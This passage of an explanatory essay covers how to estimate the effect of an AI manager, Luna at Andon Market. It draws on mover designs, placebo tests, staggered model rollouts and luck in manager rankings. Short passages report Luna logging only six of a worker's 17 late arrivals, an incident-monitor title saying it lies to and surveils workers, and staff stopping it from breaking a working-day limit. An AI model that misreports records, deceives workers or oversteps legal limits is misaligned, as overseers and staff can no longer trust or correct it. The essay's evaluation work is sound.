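# Evaluating AI agents in managerial roles when outcomes are delayed and confounded

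## What does it mean to say an AI manager made a difference?

An AI manager is a deployed system that assigns, monitors or evaluates the work of people or other AI agents. The term covers the language model, its instructions, memory and tools, and the powers its owner grants it. Companies judge human managers largely by their teams' results, and economists have long tried to work out how much about a manager can be inferred from those results. The same problem now arises for AI managers, because a team's results also depend on its members, its market and luck, and the results an owner cares about most can take months or years to appear.

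### Andon Market

Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 under an AI agent called Luna, is one of the better documented cases. Luna's developer, the startup Andon Labs, leased the premises for three years, gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a company card and internet access, and told it to set up a shop there and run it at a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, hired the staff, and runs the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay.

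One of Luna's hires arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Under the staff handbook Luna had written, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would trigger a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. But The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. According to TechFeed's summary of an article in The Decoder, Luna logged only six of the 17 late arrivals. Eventually people at Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the guidelines and consider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

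Reports differ on what came before. Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026), a Chinese article based partly on the account Andon Labs published on 14 August, describes a longer exchange. After finding the handbook, Luna proposed only a verbal warning, because its own rules required a warning before a dismissal. Staff then told Luna that they had already spoken to the worker several times, including once to give a formal warning. Luna only then assembled the full record, which included unanswered messages and $23 of snacks on the company card, and proposed dismissing the worker. Huxiu also reports 27 late arrivals among all of Luna's staff, none of which led to a formal warning from Luna.

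The Next Web, by contrast, reports that Luna spent months issuing progressive warnings and arranging extra training, and *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) attributes a similar statement about repeated warnings to Andon Labs. The versions are consistent if Luna's warnings were informal messages and people issued the single formal one, which is probably what happened. Even then, it is unclear whether Luna ran a slow disciplinary process or hardly any process at all.

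Sources also disagree about which model runs Luna. The Star and TechFeed name Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, while The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6. *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, an account from the spring, also names Sonnet 4.6, so The Next Web may have repeated the name of the launch model. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), published on 2 December, includes a photograph of the shop's tablet, on which Luna is identified as Claude Fable 5.2. Luna has most likely run on at least three models in succession.

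The shop has made sales but no profit, and Andon Labs says it never expected one.

### Why one shop settles little

We can't tell how much of the store's losses Luna caused, because nobody ran the same shop, on the same street and in the same months, under a different manager. The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) asserts that Luna's decisions "directly led to significant financial harm to the store". That may be right, but it is an AI-generated entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and a notice says the monitor does not represent the organisation's official views.

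Profit also depends on things Luna didn't control. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* gives the rent as $7,500 a month, or $90,000 a year, on a lease the founders signed before putting Luna in charge. Any manager would have needed high sales to cover that. Publicity, on the other hand, may have helped the shop. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, replies to a discussion of the shop on the technology forum Hacker News. A human-run shop with the same stock would hardly have drawn that attention. It is unclear whether the attention brings in buyers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays the headline of SFGate's report on a September visit, which said there were no customers.

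Besides prompting the dismissal, Andon Labs stopped Luna from letting one employee work every day of May, which Huxiu says would have broken a local limit on consecutive working days. When Luna planned to replace the dismissed worker with an applicant who had missed the first interview, staff argued against it until Luna dropped the plan. People stepped in specifically when Luna was about to do something illegal or, in their view, foolish, so the shop's record excludes the effects of some of Luna's worst decisions.

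Andon Labs runs a second AI-managed business, Andon Café in Stockholm, under an agent called Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove. Mona and Luna approved all 26 leave requests they received between them, according to Huxiu, and Mona offered one applicant more pay than the applicant had asked for. This second case makes it more believable that such agents tend to be lenient. It does little to show how much leniency harms the business, because the café also has no human-run counterpart, and a comparison of Luna with Mona couldn't separate the effects of the managers from those of different cities, trades and workers.

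### The manager effect

To claim that Luna made a difference is to compare two histories of one shop. Write Y(Luna) for the shop's profit over its first year with Luna in charge, and Y(alternative) for the profit the same shop would have made in the same year with something else in charge. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. The notation goes back to Jerzy Neyman's work on field trials in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended it in the 1970s to data from outside experiments. The manager effect is the difference:

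manager effect = Y(Luna) − Y(alternative)

Only one of these histories takes place. The other is a counterfactual, what would have happened to the same team under a different manager, and it can't be found in Andon Market's records. An evaluator can hope to estimate the average effect across many teams by taking the mean outcome under one manager and subtracting the mean outcome under the alternative, provided the two groups of teams are alike in other respects. The definition also separates good management from good results. A shop that loses $40,000 under Luna has a manager effect of plus $20,000 if it would have lost $60,000 under the alternative manager.

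Everything then hangs on the alternative, and the effect can change sign with it. For Andon Market there are at least four candidates.

- A human manager. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Inc. that a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier", according to The Star. That is plausible, though it concerns one decision out of thousands. A human manager also draws a salary, which a shop this small may not be able to earn back. If profit is the outcome, Luna could manage worse than a person and still leave the owner better off.
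- Another model in the same post, with the same memory, tools and instructions. A developer choosing between models wants this comparison, and Andon Labs made a start on it by giving the dismissal scenario to several other models.
- A fixed rule. Luna's handbook nearly contains one: count the late arrivals and send a written warning at the third. The worker was on time for only six shifts, so even if all six came first, the third late arrival fell no later than the ninth shift. A few lines of code would have issued the warning then, as long as the lateness was unexcused and fell within 30 days. On this one task the code would have beaten Luna. It could not have chosen the stock.
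- No manager. One employee told Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026) that his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". If he is right, Luna's effect on the daily work of the staff, compared with nobody at all, may be close to zero.

A comparison between an AI manager and "no manager" has to specify who inherits the manager's powers. The Next Web reports that two doctors tried to buy something in June while Luna was offline, but the employee on duty could not accept any form of payment because nobody had authorised it. If the shop without a manager keeps that restriction, Luna looks indispensable, since sales stop as soon as it goes offline. If the employee gets a card reader and permission to use it, Luna may look superfluous.

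A manager effect has a definite meaning only when it is reported with the alternative it was measured against, and the right alternative depends on the purpose of the comparison. An owner who would otherwise hire a person should compare Luna with that person, taking their wage into account. An owner who would otherwise let two experienced shop assistants work without a manager should compare Luna with them.

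### The model and the system around it

The lapse over the handbook was a failure of memory, and over months an agent's memory depends heavily on software outside the model, which stores notes and retrieves some of them later. A better model with the same memory might also have failed to recall the handbook, while a weaker model that received it every morning might have sent the warning on time. The outcome therefore depends on both the model and the setup, written Y(model, setup). The model's effect is the change in outcome when one model replaces another and the setup stays fixed. The system's effect is the change when the model and setup together replace a human manager, or whatever else the owner would have used. The model and setup can interact, because a strong model may get more out of a good memory than a weak one does, so the model's effect holds only for a given setup.

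Developers tend to change an agent's model and its tools together. Before Andon Market, Andon Labs worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom and lost money. For the second phase, The Next Web reports, the partners upgraded the model, added customer records, inventory tools and payment links, and expanded to three cities. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. That sequence alone doesn't show how much the model, the tools and the new locations each contributed to the improvement.

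The boundaries of the system can also be hard to draw. According to another AI-generated entry, the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), Luna runs on models from both Anthropic and Google. Fortune (2026) attributes the hiring at the Stockholm café to a "lead agent", which suggests there are also subagents, AI agents that receive their tasks from another AI agent. The reviewers at Andon Labs are part of the system too, as long as they keep reviewing. A favourable verdict on Luna with reviewers would not apply to a chain of shops that used Luna without them.

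### What managers do

A manager can change a team's results by hiring, allocating tasks and hours, monitoring, motivating and training. Luna's record is uneven across these. It hired quickly, offering some applicants a job after a single phone call of five to fifteen minutes. It allocated hours badly at first. The day after opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee asking someone to come in. Later it insisted that an employee take a day off for a friend's graduation although no colleague could cover, and the shop stayed closed that day. It could monitor staff through cameras but missed or ignored most of one worker's lateness. There is little evidence about motivation, but it is not all bad. The employee who spoke to Pirate Wires called it the easiest job he had ever had, though an easy job is not necessarily a well-managed one. Almost nothing is public about training beyond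 The Next Web's remark that Luna arranged some.

A single profit figure combines the effects of all these tasks, which appear at different speeds. A lost rota costs a morning's sales the next day, while a poor hire can cost little in the first week and a lot by the third month. When the workers are subagents, hiring becomes choosing which model to call, training becomes mostly writing instructions, and motivating workers in the human sense is mostly no longer part of the job.

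### A simple model of results

A rough accounting identity helps to keep the causes apart:

outcome = team ability + manager effect + match effect + circumstances + noise

Team ability is what the workers would produce under the stated alternative in ordinary conditions. The manager effect is what this manager adds to that, on average across teams. The match effect is the part that depends on how well a particular manager suits a particular team. For example, a lenient manager may do well with conscientious staff and badly with a worker who tests the limits. Circumstances are external conditions that someone could in principle record, such as rent, season or roadworks. Noise is what remains of the outcome after accounting for the other four.

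In an invented example, manager A runs the North shop and manager B runs the South shop. Monthly takings are in thousands of dollars. Both managers' effects are relative to the same alternative, the human manager the owner would otherwise have hired.

| Component | North, manager A | South, manager B | North minus South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team ability | 50 | 54 | −4 |
| Manager effect | +6 | +2 | +4 |
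| Match effect | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Circumstances | −8 | +3 | −11 |
| Noise | −2 | +1 | −3 |
| Takings | 45 | 61 | −16 |

Manager A is better than B by $4,000 a month, but A's shop takes $16,000 less than B's. An owner who saw only the bottom row would promote B. Suppose A ran South instead, with a match effect of zero and everything else there unchanged. South would then take 54 + 6 + 0 + 3 + 1 = 64, which is $3,000 more than under B. That $3,000 is the difference between two potential outcomes for the same shop. It is smaller than the $4,000 gap between the managers because B happened to suit South's team. If B suited the team well enough, B would be the right manager for South even though A is better on average.

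The identity assumes that its terms can simply be added, but a good manager may be worth far more in a crisis than in a quiet month. It also treats team ability as given, but Luna hired every member of its own team. If an evaluator measures those workers' ability in August and subtracts it, Luna gets neither credit nor blame for its hiring. The first row should instead contain the team's ability on the day the manager took over. If the manager started with no staff, the row should contain the ability of the team the alternative manager would have hired, which can't be observed.

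### Four difficulties

The invented example shows every row of the table, but a real evaluator sees only the last row and perhaps some of the circumstances, and has to infer the rest. Four things make this inference difficult.

Noise is the most familiar of them. Suppose that a shop's weekly takings vary with a standard deviation of $1,000 for reasons no manager controls, and that a better manager adds $200 a week. Even if the weeks are independent, an evaluator needs about 390 shop-weeks under each manager for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the conventional 5% significance level. In a single shop, which is all Luna has, that takes seven and a half years per manager. A company can collect the 390 weeks in a month by installing the same AI manager in a hundred shops at once, which it can't do with a person.

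Delay is harder to overcome. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a post in which Andon Labs points out that a shop that keeps opening late loses sales and then loses customers' trust in its opening hours. The lost sales show up in the same day's takings, but the lost trust shows up later, if anyone can detect it at all. So does any loyalty that Luna earned by granting every request for leave. The lease runs for three years, while the model behind Luna seems to have changed at least twice in eight months. By the time the slow results arrive, the model that caused them will be long out of use. Its successors inherit its hires, stock and reputation, so their results include carryover, the effects of an earlier manager that persist after another takes over.

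Output is shared when several parties contribute to a single figure for the team. Huxiu describes a morning when an employee told Luna to expect a half-hour delay and then went silent. Luna had replied to relax and stay safe, and the shop opened an hour and a half late. The lost sales came from the employee's conduct, Luna's tolerance of earlier lateness, and a rota with nobody else on it, but the sales records don't show how much each contributed. To separate a manager's contribution from a worker's, an evaluator has to see one vary while the other stays the same. That has hardly happened at Andon Market, because Luna chose all the workers it has managed there and they have had no other manager there.

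The last difficulty, non-random assignment, is the most dangerous because it can produce a precise but wrong answer. Owners choose which teams get an AI manager, often for reasons that can also affect results. A cautious company might start with its steadiest branch, and a desperate one with the branch it was about to close. Workers also choose where to apply. Several computer science students applied to Andon Market out of curiosity, and Luna turned them down for lack of retail experience. If AI managers get the steady branches, those branches will do well and the AI will seem to be the cause. This is confounding, in which a difference in outcomes seems to be caused by the manager but comes from something else that varies with the manager.

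Small trials almost inevitably face confounding because they have so few managers and sites. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines and six language models. If each model had run only its own machine, it would have been impossible to distinguish the best model from the best location, however long the machines ran.

Collecting more data reduces noise, and waiting overcomes delay, but neither removes confounding. If every AI manager in the country ran a steady shop and every human manager a struggling one, an estimate based on ten thousand shops would be as misleading as one based on ten, with a smaller margin of error. Economists therefore ask about identification before sample size. They ask under what conditions unlimited data would be enough to estimate the manager effect. No such conditions currently hold for Andon Market. They begin to hold when managers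 change teams, or teams change managers, for reasons unrelated to how well the team was about to do.

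## Can records of who managed whom reveal a manager's effect?

Evaluators can sometimes estimate a manager's effect from these records using what economists call a mover design, which relies on managers who change teams or teams that change managers. They need only personnel records and a regular measure of each team's output, which many companies already have. Most of the difficulty comes from the reasons for the moves.

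### Two shops and a swap

Suppose the two invented shops swap managers after a month, with North starting under manager A and South under manager B. To keep the arithmetic short, this version leaves out noise and match effects and merges each shop's team and circumstances into one permanent figure. In thousands of dollars a month, that figure is 42 for North and 57 for South. As before, A adds 6 and B adds 2. The second month is December, which adds 5 at both shops.

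| Shop | First month | December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 48 (under A) | 49 (under B) | +1 |
| South | 59 (under B) | 68 (under A) | +9 |

The evaluator sees only the takings. In the first month A's shop, North, takes 11 less than B's shop, South, mostly because North is the worse shop. The managers then swap shops. North's takings change by the December effect minus A's advantage over B, and South's change by the December effect plus that advantage. Subtracting North's change from South's gives 8, which is twice A's advantage, so A is better than B by 4. Adding the two changes gives 10, which is twice the December effect.

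The comparison also works if only one site changes managers. If a third manager had replaced A at North while B stayed at South, the change in South's results would have been the December effect, and the rest of the change in North's results would have been the gap between A and the new manager.

Match effects change what the swap measures. If the match effects from the earlier example are restored, with none for B at North, the swap gives 3 instead of 4. This is correct for these two shops, since A would take 3 more than B in either, but it is not A's average advantage across all teams.

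### From two shops to thousands

With many sites and many moves, a regression does the subtraction for all of them at once:

log output(s,t) = site(s) + manager(m(s,t)) + time(t) + controls(s,t) + error(s,t)

Here s is a site, t is a month, and m(s,t) is the manager of that site in that month. The site effect captures the site's permanent features, such as location and size. The time effect captures whatever affects all sites at once, and the controls cover other recorded differences, such as how long the staff have worked there. The logarithm turns the effects into rough percentages. *Managers and Productivity in Retail* (Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson, 2023) fits a version without further controls to monthly sales per employee at thousands of stores belonging to an American and a British retailer. When the data cover individual workers, a worker effect replaces the site effect. *The Value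 of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2015) does this for a large service company whose computers timed every customer transaction.

If one manager runs a store for the whole period and never works anywhere else, no calculation can separate the manager's effect from the store's. Luna and Andon Market are in this position.

The regression can also compare managers only within a connected set, a group of sites linked by shared managers, directly or through other sites. If a company's managers move within the East Coast or within the West Coast but never between the two, the regression can't show whether the best manager in the East is better than the best in the West. The American retailer's data split into about 890 connected sets, most of them a single store with a single manager, and the four largest contained only 13 to 18 managers each. At the service company, workers changed bosses 4.7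 times on average over the period, so Lazear and colleagues could place all but 11 of 1,940 bosses in one set.

### What has to be true

The most important condition is that managers' moves are unrelated to coming changes in performance. Suppose a burst pipe had cut North's takings to 42 in the first month, and the owner blamed A and brought in B. North still takes 49 in December, so its change is now +7, and the estimate of A's advantage from the swap is (9 − 7)/2 = 1. The estimate has fallen by three quarters because the recovery from the burst pipe is counted as B's effect.

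Something similar seems to happen in real shops. At one of the two retailers, Metcalfe and colleagues found that a store's sales and productivity fell before its manager left and recovered once the replacement arrived. At the other, the outgoing manager's earnings fell in the months before the move. The data didn't record why managers left. Metcalfe and colleagues argue that staffing rules and company needs drive many of the moves, and that a bad month biases the estimates only if it is more likely to make good managers leave than bad ones, or the reverse. This argument is more reassuring for averages over hundreds of managers than for an individual manager's score that rests on a single move after a bad month.

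Many kinds of non-random assignment don't bias the estimates, though. A company can send its best managers to its best sites, or to its worst, because the site effects already account for permanent differences between sites. Fenizia (2022), in *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector*, studied offices of the Italian social security agency and identified three kinds of sorting that would bias the estimates: sending managers to offices that particularly suit them, to offices whose performance is already rising or falling, or to offices that have just had an unusual quarter.

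Fenizia's setting offers some protection against confounding because an anti-corruption law makes managers of the main offices rotate every five years, whatever their results, although smaller branches are exempt. She also found that productivity was roughly flat in the four quarters before a change of manager and jumped afterwards. Adding a separate term for each pairing of manager and office barely improved the model's fit, which suggests that match effects were small.

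Manager effects must also be stable, because the regression gives each manager one number for the whole period. But managers learn, and their effects can persist after they leave. Lazear and colleagues estimated that about 35% of a boss's effect on a worker's output remained six months after the worker stopped working for that boss, and 26% after a year. A successor's early results therefore partly reflect the predecessor's work. Fenizia left out each new manager's first quarter because new managers need time to change how an office works.

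The equation above also assumes that the effects add together, so a manager who raises output by 10% in one shop raises it by 10% in every shop. This was close to true at the service company, where pairing the better bosses with the better workers instead of the worse ones would have raised output by less than 1%.

Finally, there must be enough moves to connect the sites, and too few moves also exaggerate the differences between managers. *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025) uses the design for a retail chain but calls its assumptions "demanding".

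### How much managers seem to matter

The three studies used different measures, so the last column of this table expresses each result as the gain from replacing a manager at the 10th percentile with one at the 90th. The first two figures are conversions, and the one for the Italian offices assumes that manager quality is normally distributed.

| Study | Managers and teams | Output measure | Gain from 10th to 90th percentile |
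|---|---|---|---|
| Lazear and colleagues | 1,940 bosses, 23,878 workers | Transactions per hour | About 13% of a team's output |
| Fenizia | 851 managers, 494 offices | Claims processed per worker, weighted by complexity | About 26% |
| Metcalfe and colleagues | 3,584 managers, 2,773 stores | Sales per employee | 22% to 82%, depending on the connected set |

Shop managers may have more scope to affect results than supervisors of routine work, as Metcalfe and colleagues suggest. But the top of their range is doubtful. In one of the American retailer's sets, the estimated variance of the store effects was 180% of the total variance in productivity and that of the manager effects was 101%, with a large negative covariance offsetting the excess. This probably means that manager effects could hardly be separated from store effects in that set.

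For the service company, Lazear and colleagues report a standard deviation of 4.74 transactions an hour for bosses and 1.33 for workers. These figures can't be compared directly, because the one for bosses is a total over a team of nine. Per worker, it is about half a transaction an hour, or 5% of output, which is less than the typical difference between two workers.

These numbers don't show how the better managers got better results. In the Italian offices, a manager rated 10% better raised output by only 1.7% over six quarters but reduced the workforce by 4.9%, mostly through retirements of older employees. Managers had little power to hire or fire. Fenizia's explanation, based partly on anecdote, is that good managers gave prestigious and better-paid tasks to more productive juniors, and some senior staff then left. The agency's index of service quality did not fall.

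Both Fenizia and Metcalfe and colleagues found that the better managers tended to work at the worse sites. Companies may do this deliberately to bring every site up to a minimum standard, or the pattern may be an artefact of which pairings end. Suppose half of all managers and half of all stores are good, scoring +1, while the rest score −1. A company pairs them at random and keeps a pair together only if both are good. The pairs it breaks up are good managers in bad stores, bad managers in good stores, and bad managers in bad stores, in equal numbers. Among those pairs the correlation between manager and store is −0.5, although across the whole company it is zero. A mover design relies mostly on data from the pairs that break up. An owner who replaces an AI manager only where the shop is struggling would produce the same misleading correlation.

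Fenizia calculated that assigning the best managers to the largest and most productive offices would raise the agency's output by at least 6.9%. Reassignment can produce such gains because a good human manager can be in only one place. A company that has found its best AI manager can use it for every team, unless it is a poor fit for some teams or costs too much to run.

### Chief executives and backdated arrivals

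The best-known mover study, *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003), followed slightly over 500 executives who had each spent at least three years at each of two or more large American firms. It allowed for differences between firms and years, then added a term for each executive to the equation. This raised the explained share of variation in return on assets by more than five percentage points, even after a statistical penalty for the extra terms. Executives also seemed to carry habits with them. One who had run up an extra 1% of debt at the first firm tended to run up about half that extra at the second.

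Bertrand and Schoar state that they are not estimating causal effects, because firms do not hire executives at random. A board that already plans to make acquisitions may hire an executive known for making them. To see how far this explained their results, they repeated the analysis as if each executive had joined the second firm three years earlier than they really did. If the changes had begun before the executive arrived, the false dates would have produced effects too, but nearly all of those effects were close to zero.

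In a 2010 paper, Jesse Rothstein used the same idea to test the models used in studies of teachers. A teacher can't affect what pupils learned before they met. But using data from North Carolina, he found that standard models estimated large "effects" of fifth-grade teachers on their pupils' progress in fourth grade. The most likely explanation is that schools were sorting pupils into classes in ways the models didn't account for, and that this sorting also biased the estimates for fifth grade.

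To apply the placebo test to managers, an evaluator estimates each manager's effect and then checks whether it predicts the team's results from before the manager took over. Lazear and colleagues checked whether the quality of new workers' second boss predicted their performance under their first, whom the company had assigned more or less at random. One version of the test found no relationship, and another found a detectable but very small one. Fenizia's estimates also passed the test, because managers' estimated quality was unrelated to how fast their offices had been growing before they took over.

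Passing this test is encouraging, but the test only detects owners who assign managers in response to what has already happened. It misses an owner who knows that an office block will open next to one site in spring and sends a favourite manager to that site in February. Bertrand and Schoar concede that their own test has a similar gap, because a board might decide on a new strategy and then wait for the new executive before starting it.

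Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) pressed this objection in *Managers with and without Style*. If chief executives impose their own style on a firm, its policies should shift unusually far, in either direction, when one of them leaves. Fee and colleagues found no such shifts after departures the firm had not chosen, but did find them after departures that were part of its own decisions. Their summary of an earlier version, which Small (2011) posted as *Managers Who Lack Style*, covers 8,615 firms and counts deaths, health problems and, in some parts, ordinary retirements as unchosen. It reports no significant abnormal change in growth, investment, debt or profitability after these departures.

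The 2013 paper interprets this to mean that boards want a change and pick somebody to carry it out. The executive may then be a cause of the change, but a record of debt-cutting at one firm is weak evidence of what the same person would do at another.

They also argue that the standard F-test, which checks whether all the manager effects could be zero, is inappropriate here. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) give good reason to agree in *Revisiting managerial "style"*. They tried to replicate Bertrand and Schoar's results and mostly got weaker ones. When they randomly assigned the executives' periods of service to firms where those executives had never worked, the results were generally as strong as with the real data. This is probably because a firm's debt or research spending drifts slowly, so adding a separate term for almost any five-year stretch improves the model's fit, whoever was in charge.

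An evaluator of AI managers can easily run this check by shuffling the managers' names among the shops and rerunning the regression. If the managers seem to differ as much after the shuffle as before, the original result is probably not evidence of a manager's effect.

The evidence on supervisors is generally much stronger than the evidence on chief executives, because workers change supervisors often, on schedules set in advance, and their output is recorded daily.

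### When the manager is suddenly gone

A death or a hospital stay removes a manager without anyone deciding that the team needed a change. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken used this in a 2005 paper on national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, comparing each country's economic growth before and after the death. A successor may be better or worse, so the changes could average out to zero even if leaders matter. They therefore tested whether growth shifted by more than usual in either direction. It did, most clearly in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints.

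*Good and Bad CEOs* (2026) applies the idea to 449 chief executives of listed American firms who died between 1980 and 2012. Of these, 152 died suddenly, for example in car accidents, and 297 died after some sign of illness. A firm with a sick chief executive can prepare a successor and may already have lacked direction for months, so the period before the death is a poor guide to how the firm performs under normal management.

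Hospital stays have a different advantage: the manager usually returns to the same firm, so the match between manager and firm stays constant. Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon studied Danish firms whose chief executives were hospitalized. Profitability fell during these absences, but there was no similar effect when other senior executives were in hospital.

These designs can also compare having a manager with having none, which mover designs can't. A mover design compares managers only with one another, so it could show that A is better than B when both are worse than having no manager. To estimate the average boss's value, Lazear and colleagues had to assume that a boss at the 10th percentile contributes as much as a worker at the 90th, which put a typical boss's contribution at about 1.75 times a typical worker's output. An absence shows more directly what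 happens without the manager, at least while it lasts. A two-week absence shows the value of approving orders and settling disputes, but almost nothing about the value of hiring or training.

### Model upgrades as moves

For an AI manager, m(s,t) in the regression is the version in charge of site s in week t, where a version is the model together with its instructions, memory and tools. Someone has to log which version ran each site each week. Retailers know who ran each store in each month, but press reports disagree about which model has been running Luna.

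AI managers suit the design unusually well in one respect, because the same version can run a hundred shops at once. Two versions that have both worked in a few of the same shops therefore soon connect all the shops in a chain. That leaves only a handful of manager effects to estimate, each from many shops.

However, owners tend to upgrade everywhere at once. Suppose a chain of 100 shops installs a new model on 1 December and takings rise by 20%. Christmas would have raised takings anyway. In the regression, the term for the new version and the time effects for December both start at every shop in the same week, so any split of the 20% between the model and the season fits the data equally well. This would be true even with a thousand shops.

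A staggered rollout fixes this. The chain picks 50 shops by lottery to upgrade in December and upgrades the other 50 in January. If December takings rise by 20% at the upgraded shops and by 16% at those still waiting, the upgrade accounts for about 4 percentage points. The lottery matters because it stops the owner from choosing which shops go first. If there was no lottery, the evaluator can use the placebo test as a partial check, comparing how the two groups were doing in October and November, before either had the new model.

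In the later stages, the standard regression can mislead because it also compares sites that are switching with sites that have already switched, as Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021. Suppose an upgrade adds 2 to a shop's takings in its first month and 6 in its second, as the new manager gets to know the shop, and nothing else changes. If the first group upgrades in December and the second in January, the first group's takings rise by 4 between those months and the second's by 2. Compared with the first group, the second seems to have lost 2 by upgrading, although the upgrade helped every shop. Evaluators can avoid this error by comparing upgraded shops only with shops still waiting to upgrade.

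A shortage of waiting shops also limits what the chain can learn from a rollout about delayed results. After the January wave, no shops are left waiting, so the comparison covers only one month of effects. Customers' trust in the opening hours takes longer than that to build or lose, and effects on workers' later careers, which Virginia Minni has studied by following changes of manager, take years to appear. To measure such outcomes, the chain would have to keep some shops on the old version for just as long. It may not want to if the new version looks better after a month, and the provider may withdraw the old model before the comparison is finished.

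A human manager who changes shops takes their experience along, but someone has to decide what happens to an AI manager's memory. If the notes on staff and suppliers stay with the shop, the next version inherits them, and its results include carryover from the old one. If the owner wipes the notes, the new version starts without them and may look worse for some weeks. Either rule can work as long as every switch follows it. The new version is also at a disadvantage if the owner spent months tuning the instructions to the old model. Leaving out the first weeks after a switch, as Fenizia left out the first quarter, would help with the missing notes but not with badly fitting instructions.

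### Project Vend and bundled changes

Upgrades to an AI agent usually come several at a time, which makes their effects hard to separate. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claudius, the shopkeeping agent, a newer model, better tools, and a supervising agent in the role of chief executive. Results improved, but the before-and-after comparison can't establish that either the supervisor or the newer model caused the improvement.

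The new model, the tools and the supervisor can each be present or absent, which gives eight possible configurations. The comparison covers only two of them, the one with none present and the one with all three. If the weekly result improved by $150, an invented figure, the new model may have contributed all of it, or the tools may have added $200 while the supervisor cost the business $50. Both explanations fit the result exactly, as do countless others.

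Even the $150 might not be due to the three changes together, because the project also expanded to new cities and the second phase ran at a different time. If all the shops changed together, there was no unchanged shop to show what would have happened without the changes.

The combined effect of several changes can be measurable even when their separate effects aren't. Muñoz and Otero Ruiz-Tagle (2025) found in *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* that mortality in Chilean public hospitals fell by 8% after the government introduced competitive recruitment and better pay for their chief executives. A health minister who can introduce both may not need to know how much each contributed, but a developer deciding whether to pay for a supervising agent needs to know how much the agent itself contributes.

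If the effects of the three changes add up, the developer can run just four configurations side by side: the original system, and the original with each change made alone. If a better model uses the tools better or needs a supervisor less, the developer may have to run all eight combinations. To measure the supervisor's manager effect, the developer has to compare shopkeeping agents that have the same model and tools in the same weeks and differ only in whether they have a supervisor.

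### Outages and retirements

An outage at the model's provider takes an AI manager offline for reasons unrelated to whether a particular shop was about to have a good day, so it might substitute for a human manager's hospital stay.

Using a provider outage to measure a manager's effect has several flaws. An outage hits every shop that uses the provider at once, so the evaluator needs comparison shops with human managers or a different provider. Outages may be more likely when demand on the provider is high, which may also be when shops are busiest. Most are short, and staff who expect the manager back by the afternoon will put off their questions. An outage can also remove more than management. When Luna went offline in June, the employee on duty had no authority to take payment, so the lost sales reflected the shop's rules about who could use the till as much as the absence of Luna's judgement.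 If the workers are subagents on the same provider, the outage stops them too.

A provider's withdrawal of a model is closer to a manager's death, because every owner still using the model has to switch, whether or not their shop was doing well. Shops whose models stay available can serve as the comparison.

But providers usually announce retirements in advance, so they are more like deaths after a long illness than sudden deaths. Attentive owners will have switched to a newer model months earlier. Those who wait for the deadline may be inattentive, or their shops may have been running so well that they saw no reason to switch. An evaluator can reduce this problem by grouping the shops by the model they used on the day of the announcement, before any owner could react. The comparison then shows the effect of the announced retirement on all those shops, including the ones that switched early.

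## How much of an apparent manager effect is luck?

Luck affects every estimate of a manager's effect, even when managers change teams for reasons unrelated to performance. If each manager has run only a few teams, luck can account for most of the estimated gap between the highest- and lowest-ranked managers.

### Why rankings reward luck

Suppose 50 equally good managers each run one shop for a year, and chance alone makes yearly profits vary with a standard deviation of $20,000. On average, the top shop will finish about $45,000 above the mean and the bottom shop about $45,000 below it. An owner who promotes the top manager and warns the bottom one will probably see both shops move back towards the mean the next year, and may conclude that the promotion made one manager complacent and the warning made the other improve.

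Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, found that the best and worst average records among National Football League (NFL) coaches both belong mostly to coaches who lasted only one or two seasons. Adam Walsh, who coached the Rams in 1945, had the best first season, but his second was lacklustre and he never coached professionally again. Berry and Fowler simulated leagues in which every coach was equally good, and in 62% of them at least one coach had a first season as good as Walsh's.

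They compared Walsh with the luckiest coach in each simulated league, not with a typical one, because Walsh attracts attention only because he came top. An owner who asks whether the best of 50 managers is skilled should make the same comparison. Some records pass this test. Only 5 of 10,000 simulated leagues produced a coach who did as well over 17 seasons as Bill Belichick did with the New England Patriots. But no coach's first four seasons were enough to rule out luck at the usual 5% level.

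Companies sometimes reward chief executives for luck. *Study finds that choosing a lucky CEO means bad luck* (2023) reports research by Mario Daniele Amore and colleagues, who found that lucky chief executives in less competitive industries moved jobs faster and earned more, but that the companies appointing them tended to do worse afterwards. Averaging results over a leader's whole tenure doesn't necessarily separate luck from skill. *Leader Value Added*, a study of national leaders, calls average growth during a tenure "largely useless" as a measure of the leader's contribution.

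### Why estimated effects vary more than true ones

A manager's average result over k teams combines the manager's true effect with the average luck of those teams. If luck is independent from team to team, then

variance of estimated effects = s² + e²/k

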